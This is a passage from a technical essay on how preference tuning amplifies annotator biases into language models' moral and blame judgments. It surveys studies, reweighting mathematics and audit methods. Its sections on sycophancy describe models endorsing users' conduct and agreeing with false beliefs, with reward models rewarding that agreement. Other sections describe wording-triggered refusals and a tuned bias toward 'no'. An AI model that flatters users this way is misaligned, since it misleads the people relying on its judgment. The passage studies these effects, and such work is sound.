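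Models show this leniency, but annotators may not have caused it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy was mostly in place before preference tuning. The experiments in the 2025 study offer more direct evidence about what people like.

In the first study, 804 people read a dilemma based on posts where the forum had blamed the author. They imagined themselves as the author, then read an answer that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

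| Difference made by sycophancy (7-point scales) | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far participants thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. If annotators choose between answers the same way, they will favor answers that clear the user of blame over answers that blame the user harshly. But each participant rated only one kind of answer, and a side-by-side comparison might make the flattery easier to spot. The experiments also had no group of outsiders judge the same conflicts, so they don't measure the actor-observer difference itself.

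People may dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned people to one of four versions of a chatbot for policy discussions or for feedback on their emails. Participants found the version that put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They didn't rate the deliberately sycophantic versions detectably higher than the default. But the default was already quite agreeable, and each study could have missed a modest difference because it had only about 50 people per version.

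Any audit of preference pairs should therefore consider the annotator's role. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while hh-rlhf crowdworkers choose as if they had written the request. In another experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers compared answers to a misconception that somebody else held. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. An auditor can test the effect of role by giving annotators the same matched answers and randomly assigning each one to judge as the person in the story or as an outsider.

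The auditor should also code blame of the user separately from blame of other people. If answers that blame someone else win 60 percent of the time, answers that blame the user win 40 percent, and the two are equally common, then blaming answers win half the time overall, and a regression with a single "assigns blame" trait would show no preference.

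## How a slant in preferences becomes a slant in the model

Suppose annotators choose the answer that calls a careless harm intentional 60 percent of the time. After tuning, the model may give that answer well over 60 percent of the time, or hardly more often than before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what determines the size of the change. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a reward model on preference pairs and tuning a language model against it.) They study agreement with users' false beliefs, but much of their mathematics applies to any trait of an answer.

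### Tuning as reweighting

The developer tunes the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. That starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already, so it isn't a base model in the strict sense. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the probability of giving answer $y$ to a prompt becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

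Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is that answer's reward. The strength of optimization, $\beta$, is higher when the penalty is weaker. Tuning multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, $e^{\beta r(y)}$, then divides by the average weight, $Z$, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's share of the answers then changes by

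$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_0[g]\,\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\text{Cov}_0(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

The subscript 0 marks averages over the starting model's answers. The trait becomes more common if it covaries positively with the weight, meaning answers with the trait have a higher average weight than answers without it.

Tuning can make a model call harm intentional more often even if annotators don't care about intent. They may like confident answers, and the starting model's confident answers may also be the ones that call the harm intentional. An auditor who wants to predict the model's behavior should therefore use the preference for a trait before adjusting for other traits. In the invented example of the blamed colleague, adjusting for length cut the coefficient for blame from 0.41 to 0.11. The adjusted figure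 is a better guide to what annotators think about blame, but the unadjusted one better predicts what tuning will do, provided the starting model's blaming answers are also longer.

At low strength, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change simplifies to

$$\text{change in share} \approx \beta\, p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $p$ is the trait's starting share and $\Delta$ is the reward gap, the average reward of answers with the trait minus that of answers without it. Under weak optimization, then, a positive reward gap makes the trait more common.

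The reweighting result holds for any trait that can be scored on a bounded scale, including blame and attributions of intent. But Shapira and colleagues ran experiments only on agreement with users, so applying their analysis to blame is an inference. Nobody has shown that real reward models favor answers that blame people.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a similar result for a single training step, without assuming that training reaches the best trade-off. They show that the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. They tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, five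 of nine runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. When most of the hints were wrong, they had almost no effect by the end of training.

The sum of the covariances was within 0.016 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means that the wrong hint always decides the answer. But calculating them requires the probabilities after each step, so they can explain a change but not predict it. Runs with the same proportion of correct hints sometimes ended very differently, so even an auditor who knows the reward and the data can't be sure of the outcome.

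### What a 60 percent preference can become

Suppose half of the starting model's answers to a prompt call a careless harm intentional. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60 percent preference for those answers gives them a reward advantage of 0.41, or ln 1.5. Let every answer with the trait have exactly this advantage over every answer without it. At strength 1, the two kinds of answer have weights of 1.5 and 1, with an average of 1.25, so the trait's share becomes

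$$\frac{0.5 \times 1.5}{1.25} = 0.60$$

At strength 5, the weight for answers with the trait is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and their share rises to 7.6/8.6, or about 88 percent. The model matches the annotators' preference at strength 1 and exaggerates it at any higher strength. If sixty annotators firmly supported the trait and forty firmly opposed it, only about 12 percent of the model's answers would reflect the opponents' view.

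Training code often specifies the weight of the penalty, which is $1/\beta$. A penalty weight of 0.1 means a strength of 10, at which the 60 percent preference would give the trait a 98 percent share. Even tiny slants can matter at that strength. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving annotators' preference from 50 to 53 percent changes the reward difference by only about 0.12. That change would raise the trait's share from 50 to 77 percent.

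A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the language model, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues show that it changes a trait's share by

$$N\,\text{Cov}_0(g,\, U^{N-1})$$

where $U$ is the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking of the answers matters. If every answer with the trait outscores every answer without it, the best of four lacks the trait only when all four samples lack it. The trait's share is then 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent.

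Real rewards overlap much more than that. If other qualities make rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the group averages are still 0.41 apart, best-of-four sampling gives a share of only about 60 percent. This variation would leave the 88 percent figure for tuning unchanged, because it raises the average weight of both groups by the same factor.

To measure the side-effect asymmetry in the tuned model, the auditor has to repeat the calculation for the helpful version of the story. In the invented test with matched answers, annotators chose "intentional" 66 percent of the time for the harmful version and 40 percent for the helpful one. If the starting model outputs "intentional" half the time for both, tuning at strength 5 moves the share to 96.5 percent for the harmful version and 11.6 percent for the helpful one, so the 26-point gap among annotators grows to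 85 points in the model.

Annotators who prefer "intentional" equally for harms and helpful effects can also change the percentage-point gap between the two. Suppose the starting model says "intentional" for 80 percent of harms and 20 percent of helpful effects, and annotators favor that answer 60 percent of the time in both cases. At strength 5, the model's shares become 96.8 and 65.5 percent, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to 31. The difference in log-odds stays the same, so it better measures whether the annotators added an asymmetry.

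### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

To connect the reward gap to the annotators, Shapira and colleagues use mixed pairs, in which one answer has the trait and the other lacks it. Their mixed-pair statistic is the average log-odds that annotators prefer the answer with the trait:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is drawn from the starting model's answers with the trait, $y_0$ from its answers without it, and $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the proportion of annotators who would prefer $y_1$. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the reward model fits them perfectly, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference in reward between its two answers. Averaging over the pairs then makes $B$ equal to the reward gap, so the two have the same sign.

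Auditors can rarely calculate $B$ directly from existing preference data. One vote per pair isn't enough to determine the log-odds, and the answers may come from a different model than the one the developer plans to tune. An auditor can get a better estimate by sampling answers from the starting model, collecting several votes on each mixed pair and estimating the log-odds with a regression.

A positive $B$ doesn't prove that annotators are biased, since the trait may make answers better. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that votes alone cannot distinguish a bias shared by every annotator from real merit. Facts can settle whether a user's belief is false, but not whether the indifferent chairman acted intentionally. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as an error before applying any correction to the reward, including the one Shapira and colleagues derive.

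### What limits amplification

Tuning can do little with a trait that the starting model's answers almost always have or almost never have. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the trait appears in half the answers, and it falls to zero when it appears in all or none. These are the shares after tuning or sampling with the same reward advantage of 0.41:

| Starting share | Tuning at strength 1 | Tuning at strength 5 | Best of four, if the trait always scores higher |
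|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 94% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 34% |
| 2% | 3% | 13% | 8% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A low starting share protects the model much better at low strength than at high. At strength 5, a trait that began in one answer in fifty ends up in about one in eight.

Rare but strong preferences against a trait can also stop it from spreading when optimization is weak. Suppose 90 percent of the answers that call the harm intentional are measured and win 60 percent of their mixed pairs, while the other 10 percent are abusive and win 1 percent. Answers with the trait still win 54 percent of mixed pairs overall, but their average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward gap is negative and very weak optimization makes the trait slightly rarer. Stronger optimization removes the abusive answers while the measured ones keep gaining. Above a strength of about 0.1, the trait is more common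 than at the start, and at strength 1 its share is 57 percent.

A few excellent answers on the other side have the opposite effect. Suppose all the answers that call the harm intentional have a reward of 0.41. Most of those that deny it have a reward of 0, but one in fifty has a reward of 2. The average reward gap is positive, and at strength 1 the trait becomes more common. But at strength 5, the few excellent answers make up nearly all of the output, and the trait's share falls below 2 percent. An auditor who measures only the average gap could get the direction wrong in either case.

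Finally, the reward model may not reproduce the annotators' preferences. The Bradley-Terry formula requires log-odds to add up, so if answer A beats B by 0.4 in log-odds and B beats C by 0.4, A must beat C by 0.8. Real preferences can break this rule. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which the mixed-pair statistic is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. Answers with the trait lose three of the four mixed pairs but win the fourth 98 percent of the time, which is enough to make the statistic positive.

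They also prove how large the statistic must be to guarantee a positive reward gap:

$$B > \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting annotators' preferences on mixed pairs, and the actual and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. When $\delta$ is 0.1, a statistic of 0.41 guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points, though the gap may still be positive with a larger error.

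### Tests on reward models and tuned models

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps using factual questions that included a user's opinion. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons.

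Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's previous answer with "Are you sure?" On most prompts, answers that corrected the user had the higher average reward. Some of the higher rewards for agreement may reflect style, because the two sets of instructions could produce answers that differ in length or warmth, and the researchers did not control for either. In one of the listed prompt templates, the user suggests the *correct* answer, so rewarding agreement would be appropriate.

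Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a different model. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on those with a negative gap, as predicted. The gaps therefore carried over to answers from a model that had no instructions to agree or disagree. But the same reward model measured the gaps and picked the answers, and the researchers did not measure annotators' preferences on these prompts, so the test covers the step from rewards to behavior but not the step from annotators to rewards.

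They also found that a public model tuned by reinforcement learning agreed with users more than the model it started from did. This is weaker evidence, because they compared two released models and had no control over the training.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the whole path from preferences to a tuned model, using simulated annotators whose biases they knew. They took 7,177 pairs of chatbot answers and signed most of them with first names associated with women or men and with Black or white Americans. The simulated annotators favored women's names and Black names. When two answers differed only in the signature, the annotators chose the one with the favored name 72 percent of the time for gender and 67 percent for race. The researchers then tuned two models at a strength of 10 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model.

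| Signature | Share before tuning | Share after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name | 47–50% | 96–97% |
| Black name | 52% | 99% |

The preference for Black names became nearly universal even though one of the three groups of annotators leaned the other way. The reweighting formula would put both shares above 99.9 percent. Training stopped short of that ideal solution but still turned a preference of about 70 percent into near-certainty. However, a name in a signature is unusually easy to change because the rest of the answer can stay the same.

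Results with real annotators were less uniform. In a dataset with 227 annotators, answers at least 1.5 times as long as their partners won 73 percent of comparisons, and answers with Markdown formatting beat answers without it about as often. DPO lengthened answers by an average of 96 tokens in the smaller model and 68 in the larger. Markdown use barely changed, rising from 58 to 62 percent in the smaller model and from 56 to 57 percent in the larger, both within the variation between training runs. One reason may be that only 26 percent of the comparisons involved a difference in Markdown, while 59 percent involved a clear difference in length. Ferrara and colleagues also adjusted the Markdown rate for answer length, which would hide any increase that came from longer answers.

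The tuned models had still picked up the preference for Markdown. The scores implied by their probabilities predicted annotators' choices about 7 points more accurately when the answers differed in formatting than when they didn't. A preference for blame could likewise affect a model's scores with little visible change in its answers, especially if few training pairs differ in whom they blame.

### Labeling one's own prompts

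Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators would prefer agreement to accuracy. An annotator may find an agreeing answer more supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers, because that person is certain to hold the belief in it. They therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that developers who let people label answers to their own prompts will get more sycophantic reward models and language models than those who use separate labelers.

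The comparison of preference datasets by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives the conjecture some indirect support. Chatbot Arena voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, favored answers that agreed with mistaken moral claims. Their preference for such answers rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while among the hh-rlhf crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. But the datasets differ in other ways, so the contrast may have nothing to do with who wrote the prompts.

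For blame, the conjecture seems most plausible when users describe their own conflicts. Someone who believes a colleague sabotaged them will probably prefer an answer that says so, while a separate labeler has no stake in the conflict. Using separate labelers would reduce the side-effect asymmetry much less, because most of them would probably share the user's view.

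## Comparing a model's judgments before and after tuning

Researchers can look for an effect of tuning without studying the annotators by asking a base model and its tuned version the same questions. If only the tuned version shows an asymmetry, something in tuning probably produced it. But this works only if the base model can answer the questions.

### The Knobe effect in six pairs of models

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) ran this comparison for the Knobe effect in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model then rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally. Each model rated every scenario 283 times, with some randomness in its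 answers, because an earlier study of these scenarios had 283 participants.

| Model and release date | Harmful, base → tuned | Helpful, base → tuned | Gap, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 3.61 → 8.06 | 3.55 → 6.39 | 0.06 → 1.67 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (2024) | 3.63 → 6.97 | 3.68 → 5.27 | −0.05 → 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 5.59 → 8.15 | 5.35 → 6.55 | 0.24 → 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B (2024) | 3.56 → 7.76 | 3.65 → 4.68 | −0.09 → 3.08 |
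| Gemma-2-9B (2024) | 4.76 → 9.92 | 4.25 → 6.09 | 0.51 → 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B (2024) | 4.83 → 9.83 | 4.44 → 3.76 | 0.39 → 6.07 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The gap between intent ratings for harmful and helpful side effects grew after tuning in all six model pairs. In five of them, ratings for helpful side effects rose too, so tuning mostly made the models more likely to rate any side effect as intentional, especially harmful ones. After tuning, only the two larger Gemma models had a clearly wider gap than people, while the Llama and Mistral models had a gap about half the human size. The human figure is rough because it comes from 22 participants who rated 20 of the scenarios.

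The statistical tests treat the 283 ratings almost as if they came from 283 respondents, though Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't. More ratings from one model give a more precise average for these 80 scenarios, but they can't show that the gap would appear in new scenarios. An auditor should first average the ratings for each story, then calculate the confidence interval using the number of stories as the sample size.

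### What layer patching did

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to find where in the model the effect arises. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every piece of the text and passes it on. A base model and its tuned version have the same layout, so a researcher can move these numbers from one to the other.

In layer patching, the researcher runs a scenario through the base model, copies a chosen layer's output into the tuned model at the same layer, and runs the tuned model's remaining layers from there. This requires no retraining. Raimondi and colleagues tried it at every layer. At the most effective layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. They concluded that tuning puts the Knobe effect into a few middle-to-late layers, and that a targeted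 intervention can remove it.

The procedure doesn't isolate a single layer, because the numbers after layer 11 contain the results of everything the base model did in the earlier layers. The patched model is a hybrid of the base model's lower layers and the tuned model's upper ones, so it isn't surprising that it loses a habit the base model doesn't show. The near-zero figures are also the smallest gaps among dozens of layers. A small gap would also appear if patching a layer made the ratings erratic or all the same, and the paper doesn't report the patched ratings.

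As further evidence, Raimondi and colleagues found that activations differed more between harmful and helpful scenarios in the tuned models than in the base models. But a model could distinguish harmful scenarios from helpful ones and still rate both as equally intentional.

They also report that patching costs the models little ability, with losses of around 1 percent. That is true of the average over four benchmarks, but the average hides larger changes. These are the scores on two of the four, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions):

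| Model | MMLU: base, tuned, patched | TruthfulQA: base, tuned, patched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.634, 0.681, 0.644 | 0.451, 0.541, 0.534 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.595, 0.534, 0.593 | 0.426, 0.559, 0.461 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.690, 0.719, 0.697 | 0.454, 0.602, 0.554 |

Patching lowered Mistral's TruthfulQA score by 0.10, nearly three quarters of what tuning had added. Its average score barely changed because patching also reversed a drop in MMLU that tuning had caused. Llama and Gemma lost about four fifths of their MMLU gains from tuning. Patching seems to undo a good deal of tuning rather than remove one bias. None of the four benchmarks measures how well the patched model still follows instructions in conversation, which is much of what tuning is for.

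### Could the base models answer the question?

The base models' average ratings all lie between 3.5 and 5.6, near the middle of the scale. The models may judge harmful and helpful side effects alike, or their ratings may depend little on the story, since base models don't reliably answer questions.

The spread of the ratings weakly supports the second explanation. In the three main base models, the average rating over 40 scenarios had a standard deviation of about 0.6 across rounds. If the ratings within a round were independent, single ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.6 × √40, or 3.8 points. Picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would give 3.2. However, the researchers used a fixed random seed, which may have correlated the ratings within a round. If it did, single ratings varied by less than 3.8 points.

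More direct evidence comes from a newer model. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Gemma 4 12B (2026) rate people's motives on a six-point scale. Some texts stated a motive outright, and others stated its opposite. The tuned model's ratings of the two kinds differed by 2.3 to 2.7 points, but the base model's differed by only about 0.5, even though its prompt included four example ratings. Wu and Shi concluded that the comparison between versions was uninformative.

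If the older base models compressed the scale fivefold in the same way, Llama-3.1-8B's tuned gap of 1.60 would correspond to a base gap of about 0.3, and Gemma-2-9B's 3.83 to about 0.8. The measured base gaps were 0.24 and 0.51. The base gaps for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B are further below the values that compression predicts. The factor of five comes from a different model and prompt, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a base model could already have much of the asymmetry and be unable to express it on a scale. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that tuning amplified asymmetries already latent in the base models.

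Control questions would help to settle this. For each scenario, the auditor writes one version in which the agent aims at the effect and another in which the effect is an unforeseeable accident. Any competent reader should rate the first near 10 and the second near 0. With $A$ for the rating of the aimed-at effect, $N$ for the accident and $S$ for the foreseen side effect, the position of the side effect between the two is

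$$a = \frac{S - N}{A - N}$$

The asymmetry is then $a$ for harmful effects minus $a$ for helpful ones. With these invented ratings, the raw gap grows from 0.3 to 1.6 points, yet the asymmetry shrinks slightly, from 0.33 to 0.25:

| | Aimed at ($A$) | Side effect ($S$) | Accident ($N$) | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, harmful | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.67 |
| Base model, helpful | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 0.33 |
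| Tuned model, harmful | 9.6 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| Tuned model, helpful | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.50 |

When $A$ and $N$ are nearly equal, small changes in the ratings cause large changes in $a$. The auditor should decide in advance how large the difference between $A$ and $N$ must be, and draw no conclusion about a base model whose difference is smaller. Factual questions such as "Did Bill know the gadget would kill babies?" are a useful second check. Wu and Shi also excluded ratings when the model put less than 20 percent of its probability on valid numbers, but a model that picks valid numbers at random would pass that check.

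Even a clean difference between base and tuned models doesn't show which part of tuning caused it. Raimondi and colleagues didn't separate supervised fine-tuning from preference tuning, so their results can't distinguish a slant in the written demonstrations from a slant in annotators' choices. An auditor with access to the developer's intermediate models could ask the same questions after each stage of tuning.

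### A bias that people lack

Tuned models also have habits that people don't. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. In the first of four studies, 285 Americans and the models answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. The models were more altruistic than people in the second group. In the moral dilemmas they favored doing nothing more often than people did, which Cheung and colleagues call a stronger omission bias. (They measured which option the models endorsed, rather than how wrong the models thought it was to act.)

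The second study, with 474 people, repeated the dilemmas in logically equivalent wordings. Most of the models leaned towards "no", so their advice could change with the wording. Such a model answers no when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate, and no again when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. The third study found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, with 491 people for comparison. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. People chose to help others about half the time, whether or not that required action. The models did so about half the time when it required action, and 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

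The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the other two did not. The base model's result has the same weakness as before, because a model that answers at random has no bias towards "no". Centaur is a better control because it had learned to answer experimental questions. The comparison therefore points to chatbot tuning specifically, though only in one family of models.

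Annotators may have caused a bias in the model that people don't have themselves, because annotators judge answers rather than dilemmas. In the harmless part of hh-rlhf, for example, they often preferred answers that refused a dangerous request, and a model might extend that caution to any yes-or-no question. Tuning could also amplify a small bias that people do have. If the 4.6 points reflect a real bias in people's judgments, and annotators' choices between answers showed the same bias, the reweighting formula would turn it into a gap of 33.7 points at a strength of about 8.

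An audit of blame has to account for a model's tendency to answer "no", because "no" is the lenient answer to "Was she at fault?" but the harsh answer to "Was she blameless?" Auditors can distinguish leniency from this tendency by asking both questions.

A model's refusal to answer can look like a moral judgment. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), Himmelreich reexamined GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save several. GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to kill the one person because the wording "Should I…?" triggered refusals. When asked "Is it morally permissible…?", it favored saving the larger number 99 percent of the time.

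### Where models are kinder than people

In several recent tests, models were less suspicious of others than people are, whereas they should be about as suspicious if tuning copied people's habits of blame. The models were also lenient towards users who described their own conflicts.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment nobody gave. The physician either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The study compares ratings from two groups of 125 and 742 people with those from GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 (all 2024), and Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b (both 2025).

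On a six-point scale, the models rated the physician's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and the wish to harm or embarrass others 1.07 points lower. They also rated duty higher and self-interest lower. The smaller group of people rated the physician 0.66 points more hostile for reporting the fraud than for keeping quiet, while the corresponding difference in the models' ratings ranged from −0.38 to 0.49. Most of the models still ranked the physician's moral character across the four versions much as people did, so an auditor who compared only overall verdicts would miss the difference in how models and people rated motives.

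The study used a single story and no base models, so it can't show that tuning caused the difference. The pattern persists in newer models. In October 2026, Wu and Shi gave the same story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and all four rated a physician who reported the fraud as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

They also tested whether a model represents hostile motives internally but leaves them out of its ratings. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to estimate how strongly it represents something. In tuned Gemma 4 12B, the probes detected little hostility or self-interest, consistent with the model's low ratings. But its ratings of duty and helpfulness were well above the probes' estimates. A probe detects only one kind of internal signal, so the model may represent hostility in some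 other form.

Gemma's answers did attribute malice when the story supplied a motive. In a similar story about an insurance company, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people, depending on the version, suggested in their own words that the whistleblower wanted to hurt or embarrass colleagues. At most 1 percent of Gemma's answers suggested this, but the share rose to between 55 and 93 percent when the researchers added a sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge.

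Models also assign less fault than people do in medical cases. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The models included Llama 4 Scout (2025), GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro (both 2026). In each test story, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness.

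Models and people rated this patient almost equally responsible for the habit (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5), but the models were much less willing to say that going without the kidney was the patient's own *fault*. While 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to the other patient, models with extended reasoning did so 9.4 percent of the time and other models 24.7 percent, mostly because the models preferred to decide at random. The models also held the patient far less responsible when the patient could not easily have known the risk, while people's ratings hardly changed. The models therefore followed the principle that blame depends on what someone knew more closely than people did.

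Hosseini and colleagues argue that alignment training doesn't fully explain this, because the models actively rated allocation by behavior as unfair and extended reasoning strengthened the pattern. But tuning could instill a stable view about fairness as well as a superficial one, and the study had no base models with which to test whether it did.

Models are not lenient about everything. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment with 60 situations and 940 people. Two models, text-davinci-003 (2022) and GPT-4o, tended to rate bad acts more harshly than people did, and good and neutral acts more favorably. Leniency may be most common when a story leaves the motive unclear. The indifferent chairman's motive is clear, so a tuned model could call the harm he causes intentional and still be slow to suspect a whistleblower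 of malice.

### How narration and wording flip verdicts

A before-and-after comparison also needs verdicts that don't depend too much on how someone tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a language model rewrite 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole without changing the underlying conflicts. They then asked four models who was at fault: GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (both 2025), and DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B (both 2024).

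Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is mostly noise, because the models' verdicts changed on 4 to 13 percent of posts when they were asked again. Retelling the story in a neutral first- or third-person voice flipped 24.3 percent, but the retellings also dropped the forum's own vocabulary, so the change of voice may not explain all of these flips. Adding a line of self-justification from the narrator often increased the blame they received.

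The form of the request mattered even more. Verdicts from different structured prompts agreed only 67.6 percent of the time. When a version with no instructions was added, only 35.7 percent of cases got the same verdict under all three. Some of this disagreement may come from coding, because another model had to turn the free-form answers into verdicts, and human coders often disagreed about them. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices also shifted when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

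Base models often need a different prompt from tuned ones, so a difference between the two models' ratings could come from the prompts. Wu and Shi, for instance, gave their base model example ratings and a different closing line. Matched scenarios give some protection, because a wording that raises the ratings of the harmful and helpful versions equally doesn't change the gap between them. They don't help if the wording changes how sharply the model distinguishes the two versions. The auditor should therefore run both models on the same set of prompts, including the one designed for the base model, and report how much the gap varies across prompts.

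### Newer models and the outcome effect

Every pair in the Knobe comparison dates from 2023 or 2024, so it isn't safe to extrapolate to current models. In the Gemma family, the gap grew with model size. Another bias was weaker in a newer model. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 (2025) rate a defendant's guilt in six criminal cases. Both models' ratings depended on whether the incriminating evidence came first or last, but the effect was smaller in GPT-5.2.

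Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the outcome effect in a base model and its tuned version. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), an early study by Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, repeated eight experiments from moral and legal psychology on four tuned models: GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70B. The models' agreement with people varied between experiments, but the study can't show how tuning affected it because no base models were tested.

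The largest recent test of blame can't measure the effect either, because every story in it ends badly and there is no harmless version to compare. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini (both 2025), on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. Larger models agreed more closely with the human labels.

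*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) includes a more relevant experiment on hindsight. It compares the probability models assign to an event before and after they are told that it happened, with and without an instruction to ignore the outcome. Kneer and Machery think hindsight explains much of people's outcome-driven blame, but a model's probability estimates don't show whom it would blame.

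The auditor could use the welding story as a direct test by giving its four versions, and several other stories built the same way, to both the base model and the tuned model. The auditor then divides each model's outcome contrast by its intention contrast, in case a model uses only a narrow part of the rating scale. For the invented annotators, that ratio was 0.8/2.7, or about 0.30. If the base model's intention contrast is close to zero, its judgments barely depend on whether Jenny meant to burn her partner, and the auditor can't learn anything about tuning from its outcome contrast.

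## Separating the effect of human feedback from that of pretraining

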